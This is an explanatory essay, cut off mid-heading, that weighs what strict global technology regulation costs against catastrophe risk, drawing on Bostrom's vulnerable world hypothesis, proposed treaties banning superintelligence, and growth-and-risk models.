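# The costs of regulating technology worldwide to prevent disasters: slower progress, lost liberty and centralised power

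## What strict global regulation would prevent and what it would cost

Strict global regulation of a technology means binding worldwide limits on developing or using it, which some authority enforces even on states and individuals that do not consent. Supporters propose it for technologies that might one day kill a large part of humanity, such as engineered pathogens, new kinds of weapons and advanced artificial intelligence. A rule that covers most countries may do little to prevent such a disaster, because one laboratory in a country outside the rule could cause it. But limits that nobody can escape also slow progress, require governments to watch and restrict people, and put a great deal of power in few hands.

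In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the threshold for considering such measures at the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive today), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold below extinction because people who value living in a sovereign state could still reasonably prefer a world government to something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. An event past this threshold is a global catastrophe, but an existential catastrophe is worse. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the latter term for human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss.

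### From safety rules to a world authority

National safety rules, like those on cars or air quality, are at the mild end of regulation. A legislature can repeal them, a court can strike them down, and they apply only within one country. Such rules can still be demanding. For biology, for example, Bostrom suggests background checks on the staff of some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and a few closely monitored firms that make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine.

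Treaties on a single technology reach further. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom partly credits treaties and efforts against proliferation. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons.

Global regulation is strict when it applies regardless of consent. It can be narrow, such as the worldwide ban on advanced AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect the technology to kill everyone, want nations to enforce. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes their ban as also covering the computing infrastructure behind such systems and research into better algorithms. The broadest form would be a world authority able to forbid any kind of research anywhere. The best-known reason for wanting something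 close to that is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless states gain far greater powers to police and to cooperate.

How strict regulation has to be depends heavily on what the technology physically requires. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce, so inspectors can concentrate on a small number of plants. In a thought experiment, Bostrom supposes that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. The United States would then have had to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, close every university physics department and force out staff and students, all without telling the public why, because the explanation would have given away the dangerous secret. He expects the secret would have leaked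 anyway.

### Three costs, and why they resist a common unit

Economists come closer to measuring slower progress than lost liberty or centralised power. Slower progress means income that people never earn and medicines that arrive late or never. Much of this loss is invisible because nobody can list the inventions that a ban prevented, and even an estimate of it doesn't settle whether the regulation is worthwhile. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a regulator that caps the monthly danger from a leading AI company. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research and only then develops stronger systems. Under the most pessimistic assumption about safety research for which this plan still works, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% is a judgement by a forecasting group, the AI Futures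 Project, not a measurement. Customers lose all the value they would have had from AI services in the first two years, and 13% of it over five years. Gan reports the danger and the lost services separately and does not convert one into the other.

Government agencies in the United States do make such conversions for ordinary hazards. They put a dollar figure on each expected death and compare the total with the cost of the rule. The legal scholar Michael Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, lists problems with applying this method to catastrophes. Agencies discount the future, and at 3% a year a death averted a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of a death averted today. If everyone dies, adding up the value of each life lost leaves out the generations that would have followed. Agencies also put no number on some effects. Livermore's main complaint is that the White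 House office that checks agencies' analyses reviews rules they have already proposed, so an agency can decide to do nothing about a catastrophic risk without anyone working out the cost of that decision.

The loss of liberty would barely show up in financial costs. Bostrom estimates that governments could monitor everyone on earth continuously for less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. The main harm would be to how people live. He worries that they would become guarded and conventional, and that despotic governments would use the same equipment to protect themselves from rebellion. Everyone would live with the monitoring every day to prevent a disaster that might never have happened anyway. People also disagree about whether privacy and free inquiry can be given up for a large enough benefit, or are limits on what a government may do, however many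 lives it expects to save.

Centralised power ought to be easier to compare with a disaster, since the fear is that it would become one. Bostrom describes a world government as a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, the regime might never allow an experiment that could show people a better way. Complete and permanent tyranny of that sort would itself be an existential catastrophe, so the cost and the benefit of regulation could both be expressed as probabilities of the same kind of event. But no world government has ever existed, so there is no record from which to estimate how often one would become tyrannical.

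### How danger adds up

The usual measure of the chance of disaster is the hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, a house with a 1% chance of flooding in any year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, according to FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood*.

The same arithmetic applies to monthly rates. If the hazard rate is 1% a month, the chance of getting through a year is 0.99^12, or about 0.89, which leaves about an 11% chance of catastrophe. For a rate that acts continuously, Gan adds up the hazard over the period to get a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At 1% a month, *H* is 0.12 over a year, which again gives about 11%. Over ten years, the probability is 70%. The AI Futures Project has offered 1% a month as an example of a legal cap on the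 existential risk from each leading AI company. That cap would permit a risk of about 11% a year from each company.

State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. A person with untreated heart disease faces a similar risk, since the chance of dying on any one day is small but adds up over time. Transition risk, also called step risk, is danger that comes with the step to a new technology, however long the step takes. It resembles the risk of an operation to cure the heart disease, which concentrates the danger in a few hours. Bostrom uses this medical analogy to think about AI, and EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

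Regulators can do harm if they confuse state risk, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, with transition risk, which comes from making a technological advance. Gan points out that slowing a technology down adds months of state risk without changing the transition risk of each advance. The delay reduces transition risk only if people use the time to make the advance safer. A permanent ban avoids the transition risk altogether, but it leaves the world exposed to existing state risk for as long as the ban lasts.

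### Whose interests count

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about a rule, because they count different people.

According to the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now matter. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, and the absence of later generations does not make it worse.

The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what the living choose. On this view, extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves, since it also prevents every life that would have followed.

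On the person-affecting view, a thirty-year delay means that many of the people who matter will die waiting for better medicine. Someone who holds the impersonal view would consider the delay a small loss if it makes a long future noticeably more likely.

### An invented example

Suppose a worldwide rule slows growth in output per person from 2% to 1.5% a year for 20 years, and lowers the chance that a disaster kills 15% of humanity in that time from 5% to 4%. Suppose also that the population stays at 8.2 billion. The rule's effects are invented, but the starting output and growth rate are realistic. The World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the World* shows about $11,850 per person in 2024, in 2010 dollars, up 1.9% from the year before.

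| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 2% | 1.5% |
| Output per person after 20 years | $17,600 | $16,000 |
| Chance of the disaster | 5% | 4% |
| Expected deaths from it | 61.5 million | 49.2 million |

Output ends up about 9% lower, and the rule saves about 12 million lives in expectation. Over the 20 years, the world gives up around $130 trillion of output, or a little over $10 million per life saved. That is the same order of magnitude as the value of a statistical life, which United States agencies use to value preventing one expected death. The example leaves out a lot, which is the only reason the rule might look like a close call.

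Even if growth returns to 2% after year 20, output stays 9% below where it would have been, and by year 30 the total loss has more than doubled. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of time horizon and discount rate. An American figure for the value of a life may also be wrong for a world where the average income is far lower.

Slower growth can also cause deaths. By Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die every day, so the 12 million lives equal about 70 days of ordinary deaths. If slower growth delayed medical advances enough, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented. That depends on which research the rule restricts, so the growth figure alone is not enough to tell.

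The benefit of regulation also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament that defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters with strong records put the chance of one by 2100 at 9%, while specialists in the dangers concerned put it at 20%. The groups were proportionally further apart on extinction, at 1% and 6%. Spread evenly over the years, the specialists' 20% is close to the danger in the invented example. With the forecasters' 9%, a rule that removed the same fifth of the danger would save about 6 million lives.

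The average of 12 million lives saved also combines two very different outcomes. In 99 cases out of 100, the rule makes everyone poorer without affecting whether the disaster happens. In the remaining case, it saves 1.2 billion people. Some people would pay extra to avoid the risk of a loss that large. Those who take the impersonal view will also want to know whether the survivors could recover, because a disaster that killed 15% and then led to extinction would be incomparably worse than the table shows.

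The table leaves out lost liberty and centralised power. If enforcing the rule required an authority with even a 1% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the world would be accepting that risk to reduce the chance of a disaster, which most people would survive, by 1 percentage point. The table also treats growth and danger as independent, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that they are connected and that slower growth may prolong the world's dangerous period.

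Strict global regulation of technology has serious defenders, who argue that the world needs strong central control. Other serious thinkers argue that technical progress itself lowers the risk of disaster, that people alive today will die if technology is delayed, or that global control endangers liberty. Still others want governments to limit the speed and direction of technology without building a world authority. These groups disagree about how much risk to accept for greater wealth and longer life, what was lost by strictly regulating earlier technologies, how surveillance affects a society, and whether anyone can keep central control limited and accountable.

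## The case for strong global control

The best-known argument for strong central control comes from Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to invent.

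Bostrom's example of a black ball is an atomic bomb made from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. In his story, a ban on physics fails and the secret gets out, so governments try to control the materials. They can't do without metal, so they forbid glass-making, confiscate window panes and seize batteries. Some people hide theirs, and nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious destroy many cities. The authorities execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials, and the survivors live without electricity or glass. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more. Real atomic bombs turned out to be hard to make, but the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

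Bostrom blames the world's vulnerability on what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a forbidden act virtually impossible, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Third, people and governments have widely varied motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. His vulnerable world hypothesis predicts devastation only if these conditions last while technology keeps developing. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

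### Four kinds of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, as an easily made atomic bomb would. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

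In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something terrible. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have destroyed the other and survived fairly well, so fear alone could have started a war that neither government wanted.

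In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little harm because they have an incentive to, and the harm adds up even if none of them is powerful. A hypothetical example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, in which ordinary industry, transport and farming would warm the world by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

Type-0 vulnerabilities are accidents in which everyone involved weighs the risks, goes ahead and turns out to be wrong. Bostrom gives the example of a particle-physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form called strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can contain mistakes. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb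 would contribute nothing, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

### Would anyone want to do it?

The Type-1 danger rests on the assumption that some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that few people want to cause global catastrophes.

Surely few people would destroy a city if they could, but the argument requires only a few. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or about 8,200 people worldwide, would use a city-destroying weapon and could not be deterred. He expects their motives to include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. Hackers already attack city services for some of these reasons, although he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear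 weapon. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

The force of the objection depends on how many people could use a weapon and how likely each is to want to. Suppose a weapon lets one person devastate the world, and each person able to use it has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wanting to. If *N* people can use it, the probability that at least one wants to is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*. This is about 1% for 10,000 specialists, 63% for a million people and practically 100% for ten million. If willingness were ten times rarer, the probability for ten million people would still be about 63%.

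So the rarity of mass murderers protects us while a technology remains difficult to use, but much less once millions of people can use it. The one-in-a-million figure is also a guess. In the formula, willingness and ability are unrelated, but people who want to kill everyone may be worse than average at long, careful technical projects. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its subway attack killed just over a dozen people. But a lack of skill would offer little protection if a technology required hardly any. The other three kinds of vulnerability don't depend on anyone wanting a catastrophe.

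### Why other remedies fall short

Changing any of these conditions might prevent the catastrophe, so Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing people far more effectively, and governing the world far more effectively.

He rejects a complete halt to technology because he considers it unrealistic to expect people almost everywhere to stop inventing things, and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He wants to know what would make it safe to keep inventing. He thinks narrower restrictions can still make sense. For instance, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth an easier route to a bomb. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones can gain time, but that doesn't help in the long run if defence stays much harder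 than attack.

Changing motives would help most where only a few actors matter. If two rival superpowers came to trust each other as Finland and Sweden do, neither would be tempted to launch a first strike, even a safe one. For Type-1 dangers, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only about 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. The number could be anything from one to many thousands, and halving the supply of attackers prevents a catastrophe only if the number required lies between the old supply and half of it. If each tenfold range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, that interval covers only about three-tenths of one such range, out of several.

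More familiar precautions all have gaps. Governments can keep a discovery secret, but someone else may make the same discovery. They can control materials, unless the materials are as common as glass. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Even if one laboratory is cautious, a less cautious one can do the same research.

The remaining options are policing and world governance. A state with extremely effective preventive policing could stop almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. A world authority could deal with the incentives that states face, for example by ordering them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and sending inspectors, or by keeping its own arsenal in case any of them cheated.

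Some dangers would call for close surveillance in every country. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a single country without such surveillance would put everyone at risk. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it is otherwise well governed and refuses surveillance because its constitution protects privacy. This is perhaps the hardest part of his argument for a liberal to accept, because it means a democracy could become an international offender by respecting its citizens' rights.

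The powers he has in mind are narrower than total control. Police would need to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the world authority would need to settle only the disputes that could end in devastation. But on his argument, the authority would not have to be legitimate. In theory, it could be a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone in an emergency.

Together, the two remedies would deal with most vulnerabilities but not all of them. Bostrom notes that leaders with powerful surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions, which would raise the risk of Type-0 accidents. Stronger control at home can also make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations very effectively.

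### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extremely effective policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, which classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation requires them, and other systems monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of what else the equipment could be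 used for.

He says that monitoring the whole world this way would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year. World output in 2025 was roughly $117 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share is 0.98%. At purchasing-power prices, which adjust for the lower cost of living in poorer countries, output was a little over $200 trillion and the share is under 0.6%.

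The claim therefore holds, but only narrowly at market prices. In 2019, when the paper came out, the same calculation gave about 1.2% at market prices and 0.8% at purchasing-power prices. If the $140 is in 2019 dollars, inflation has since raised it to around $175, which brings the market-price share back to about 1.2%. Market prices are the better measure for the cameras and computers, which countries buy on world markets, and purchasing-power prices for the officers' wages.

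It is less clear that $140 is realistic, because staff alone could use it up. Keeping one officer on duty around the clock for every 1,000 wearers would take at least four full-time workers, and the budget for 1,000 wearers would be only $140,000 a year. In a rich country, four salaries would take all of that, so machines would have to do nearly all the watching. In the poorest countries, where output per person is below $1,000 a year, $140 would be more than 14% of that output, and richer countries would presumably have to pay.

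Bostrom expects savings to offset some of the cost of a global surveillance system, because if it worked as intended it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He also predicts that if atomic bombs that were easy to make had already destroyed a few great cities, there would be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With one plotter per million people, that would mean about 820,000 innocent prisoners worldwide.

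### Why not wait for a clear danger?

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a global surveillance system after a black ball comes into view. That would take many years, but a scientific paper and a blog post explaining how to misuse its findings could create a Type-1 danger within days or even hours.

He is no more hopeful about treaties negotiated at short notice. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, and disarmament would have saved much of the more than $10 trillion that countries spent on nuclear arms. Yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament. In a note, he acknowledges a more encouraging precedent, the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But replacing some industrial chemicals required a much smaller sacrifice from governments than giving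 up their most powerful weapons would.

Bostrom's compromise is to build the surveillance system early and leave it mostly unused. He cites a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people gained control of it. Bostrom suggests designs in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates, and in which officials see only the information they need. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might keep a government from rushing through a more dangerous one in a crisis.

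Leaving the system unused also weakens the protection. Somebody has to recognise the danger before the first attack to switch it on, and the argument for building early was that recognition might come too late. Full protection against a surprise would require the system to run all the time. The argument for building early is also very hard to disprove. Decades without a black ball would not show that the next discovery was safe, so supporters could always say it was too early to take the system down.

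### A reason, without a verdict

Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides until late in his paper, because he considers them widely known. Besides the timidity, despotism and permanent misrule that his critics fear, he lists some less dramatic problems. People with unpopular beliefs or unusual ways of life could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous. States would lose some useful competition and variety. A world government would be further from its citizens than any national one, so people might see it as less legitimate, and its officials might become less committed to the public interest. There would be benefits too, such as fewer wars, lower military spending and perhaps more help for the poor.

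He does not say which side outweighs the other. He concludes that vulnerability gives people *a* reason to favor stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He gives no figure for that probability.

Critics often treat the paper as a plan. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, another EA Forum essay, described it as offering a "one-size-fits-all antidote". When a commenter pointed out that Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance and makes no such claim, the essayist agreed that the wording was sloppy. Still, the critics' reading is understandable, because Bostrom gives far more space to the mechanisms of control than to their dangers.

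### A worldwide ban on superintelligence

More recent proposals would strictly control a single technology. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. Bostrom had already suggested that a race to build it could be a Type-2a vulnerability, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

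The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a treaty to stop that race. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents the text as an illustration and says its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), gives a fuller version. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the only initial members of its governing council.

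The treaty would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

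Governments would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them unavoidable. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the treaty would have to lower its limits on computation at the same rate.

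The main rule for owners of AI chips is that nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a powerful Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, training that now takes 16 chips would take less than one after three years, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

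To verify compliance, governments would first find existing chips by tracing supply chains, requiring owners to report their holdings, looking for unusual power consumption and using their intelligence agencies. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside the hardware. Researchers would face interviews, and whistleblower programmes would encourage colleagues to report forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which means that this system would scrutinise far fewer people than the Panopticon. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed outside and tried to build superintelligence, and would disrupt the work by other means if those failed.

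All this could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they regard even a 10% chance of extinction as intolerable, and they point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put it lower.

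The treaty's proponents respond to concerns about abuse of power by arguing that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious reply, but it applies only if somebody learns to control a superintelligence, and the proponents' main reason for the treaty is that nobody is likely to learn in time. Readers as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares have little reason to worry about dictatorship by AI companies, because they would expect the companies to lose control along with everyone else.

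The treaty may also be going out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues meant it to take effect before AI could do much of the work of AI research, and they warned that later controls would have to cover the use of AI systems as well as their training. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

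In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By the unveiling, a system had to exceed people across most domains or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

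The sponsors talk less about costs than MIRI does. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Casar as hoping for "medical breakthroughs" from AI and saying the bill would not pause all of it. But the bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models already have. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built. That would be a much larger sacrifice than giving up a technology nobody has yet.

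The Act would bind only people under American law, although it would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban. Donald Trump opposes such a ban and told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a joint American and Chinese pause would probably gain only a couple of years unless other countries had to stop too.

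## The case that technical progress lowers disaster risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that halting a dangerous technology may not make the world safer while the halt lasts, contrary to what supporters of a halt usually expect. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already exist and carry some danger every year. If ending that danger depends on better technology and greater wealth, slowing progress prolongs it.

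Aschenbrenner drafted the argument in 2019, while at Columbia University, and published it as a working paper in 2020. His summary for general readers, quoted on the web page for *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, was that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He then rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell. In their latest version, from December 2025, they conclude more cautiously that the rate of technological growth that makes an existential catastrophe least likely is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both wealth and safety.

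### Time spent at each level of danger

The simplest version of the model has no government and no safety policy. The hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, *A*, which keeps rising. Learning to engineer pathogens raises the hazard rate, and learning to make vaccines quickly lowers it. The cumulative risk, *X*, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and humanity's chance of surviving its own technology is e^(−*X*).

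Each level of technology adds its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there. That time is shorter when progress is faster, so

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*.

Doubling the speed of progress through some range of technology halves the risk that humanity runs in that range.

Suppose the world will spend 100 years at a level of technology with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, then 100 years at a more dangerous level with a rate of 0.3%, and will be practically safe after that. Cumulative risk is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67%. At double speed, each stage takes 50 years and cumulative risk is 0.2. If technology stays at the first level forever, the hazard rate never rises above 0.1%.

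| Chance of surviving for | Normal speed | Double speed | Permanent halt at the first level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 200 years | 67% | 82% | 82% |
| 1,000 years | 67% | 82% | 37% |
| 5,000 years | 67% | 82% | 0.7% |

After a century, speeding up looks like a mistake, because the faster world has already gone through the dangerous stage. The slower world still has that stage ahead and will spend twice as long in it. The halted world does at least as well as either of the others for 200 years and then falls steadily behind. At a constant hazard rate *h*, cumulative risk after *T* years is *hT*, which grows without limit, so the chance of survival shrinks towards zero however small *h* is.

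Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk of catastrophe might be much lower than it is now, but humanity would have to go through nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. If the century kept repeating, humanity would presumably suffer a catastrophe eventually.

At a risk of 0.1% a year, though, a world that halted technical progress would take about 690 years to reach even odds of catastrophe. That rate comes from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay, reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. At a tenth of it, even odds would take about 6,900 years. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could therefore accept the mathematics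 and still prefer a halt, at least as far as disasters are concerned. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say, in slides from January 2025, that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Stagnation should mainly worry people who care most about the distant future.

The simple model includes no reason for the danger to fall. If it never falls, or falls too slowly, cumulative risk is infinite and a temporary acceleration changes only the date of the catastrophe. A permanent acceleration can sometimes still help. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/*A*, where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* grows linearly, as 1 + *t*, cumulative risk is infinite, but if it grows as (1 + *t*)², cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37%.

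### Why a richer world might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add policy to explain why the danger might fall. Technology now sets the most that society could consume, and a planner chooses what fraction of it, *x*, people actually consume. The rest goes on safety, either as spending on things like pandemic detection or as income that people forgo because the government has banned a risky process. Consumption is *C* = *Ax*, and the hazard rate is

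δ = *c* · *A*^α · *x*^β,

where *c* is a constant, α measures how much technology adds to the danger and β measures how much sacrifice reduces it.

In the paper's illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and policy stays the same, the danger doubles. But if society keeps consumption constant and puts all the new capacity into safety, *x* halves and so does the danger. This works whenever β is greater than α. Otherwise, nobody can make the world safe without cutting consumption to nothing, and the speed of progress makes no difference to whether civilisation survives.

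The planner discounts the future at an ordinary rate, 2% a year in the illustration, and has no special concern for distant generations. At first, people are poor and another dollar of consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner accepts new technologies despite their dangers. As people get richer, another dollar matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner begins to give up consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar rise and fall for income inequality. They have since looked for it in pollution, which may get worse as a country industrialises and then improve once its people are rich enough to prioritise cleaning it up.

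In this model, the danger falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk-aversion coefficient, γ, is greater than 1. This coefficient measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person grows richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, but when it is higher, each doubling is worth less than the last and well-being approaches a ceiling.

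The reason is that the planner balances two things. One is the benefit of consuming 1% more, which is proportional to *C*^(1−γ). The other is the harm from the extra danger, which is proportional to the hazard rate multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. With γ above 1, the value of the future levels off while the benefit of more consumption keeps shrinking, so the hazard rate has to shrink with it. If γ is 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from macroeconomics, the planner eventually halves the hazard rate each time consumption quadruples. With γ below 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive level and catastrophe is only a matter of time. With γ exactly 1 it does keep falling, but too slowly to save anyone. (The economist Charles Jones uses the same coefficient to estimate how much danger people should accept in return for growth.)

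Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049. That date is not a forecast, because they chose the parameters partly to make the curve easy to see. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely from today. A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points by cutting out ten years of danger.

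Growth helps in another way once policy can respond. If people expect faster growth, the future is worth more to them, so stricter protection against disaster makes sense now, even before anyone is richer.

None of this is a case for deregulation. In the model, progress lowers risk largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". With the simulation's parameters, technology goes on growing at 2% a year, but the planner gives up so much for safety that growth in consumption eventually slows to 0.8%. That sacrifice is far larger than the one in the invented example of a worldwide rule, where growth falls from 2% to 1.5% for 20 years. Even then, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Anyone who finds the model persuasive should expect the dangerous period to last for centuries and want expensive safety measures for most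 of it.

### How fast is safest?

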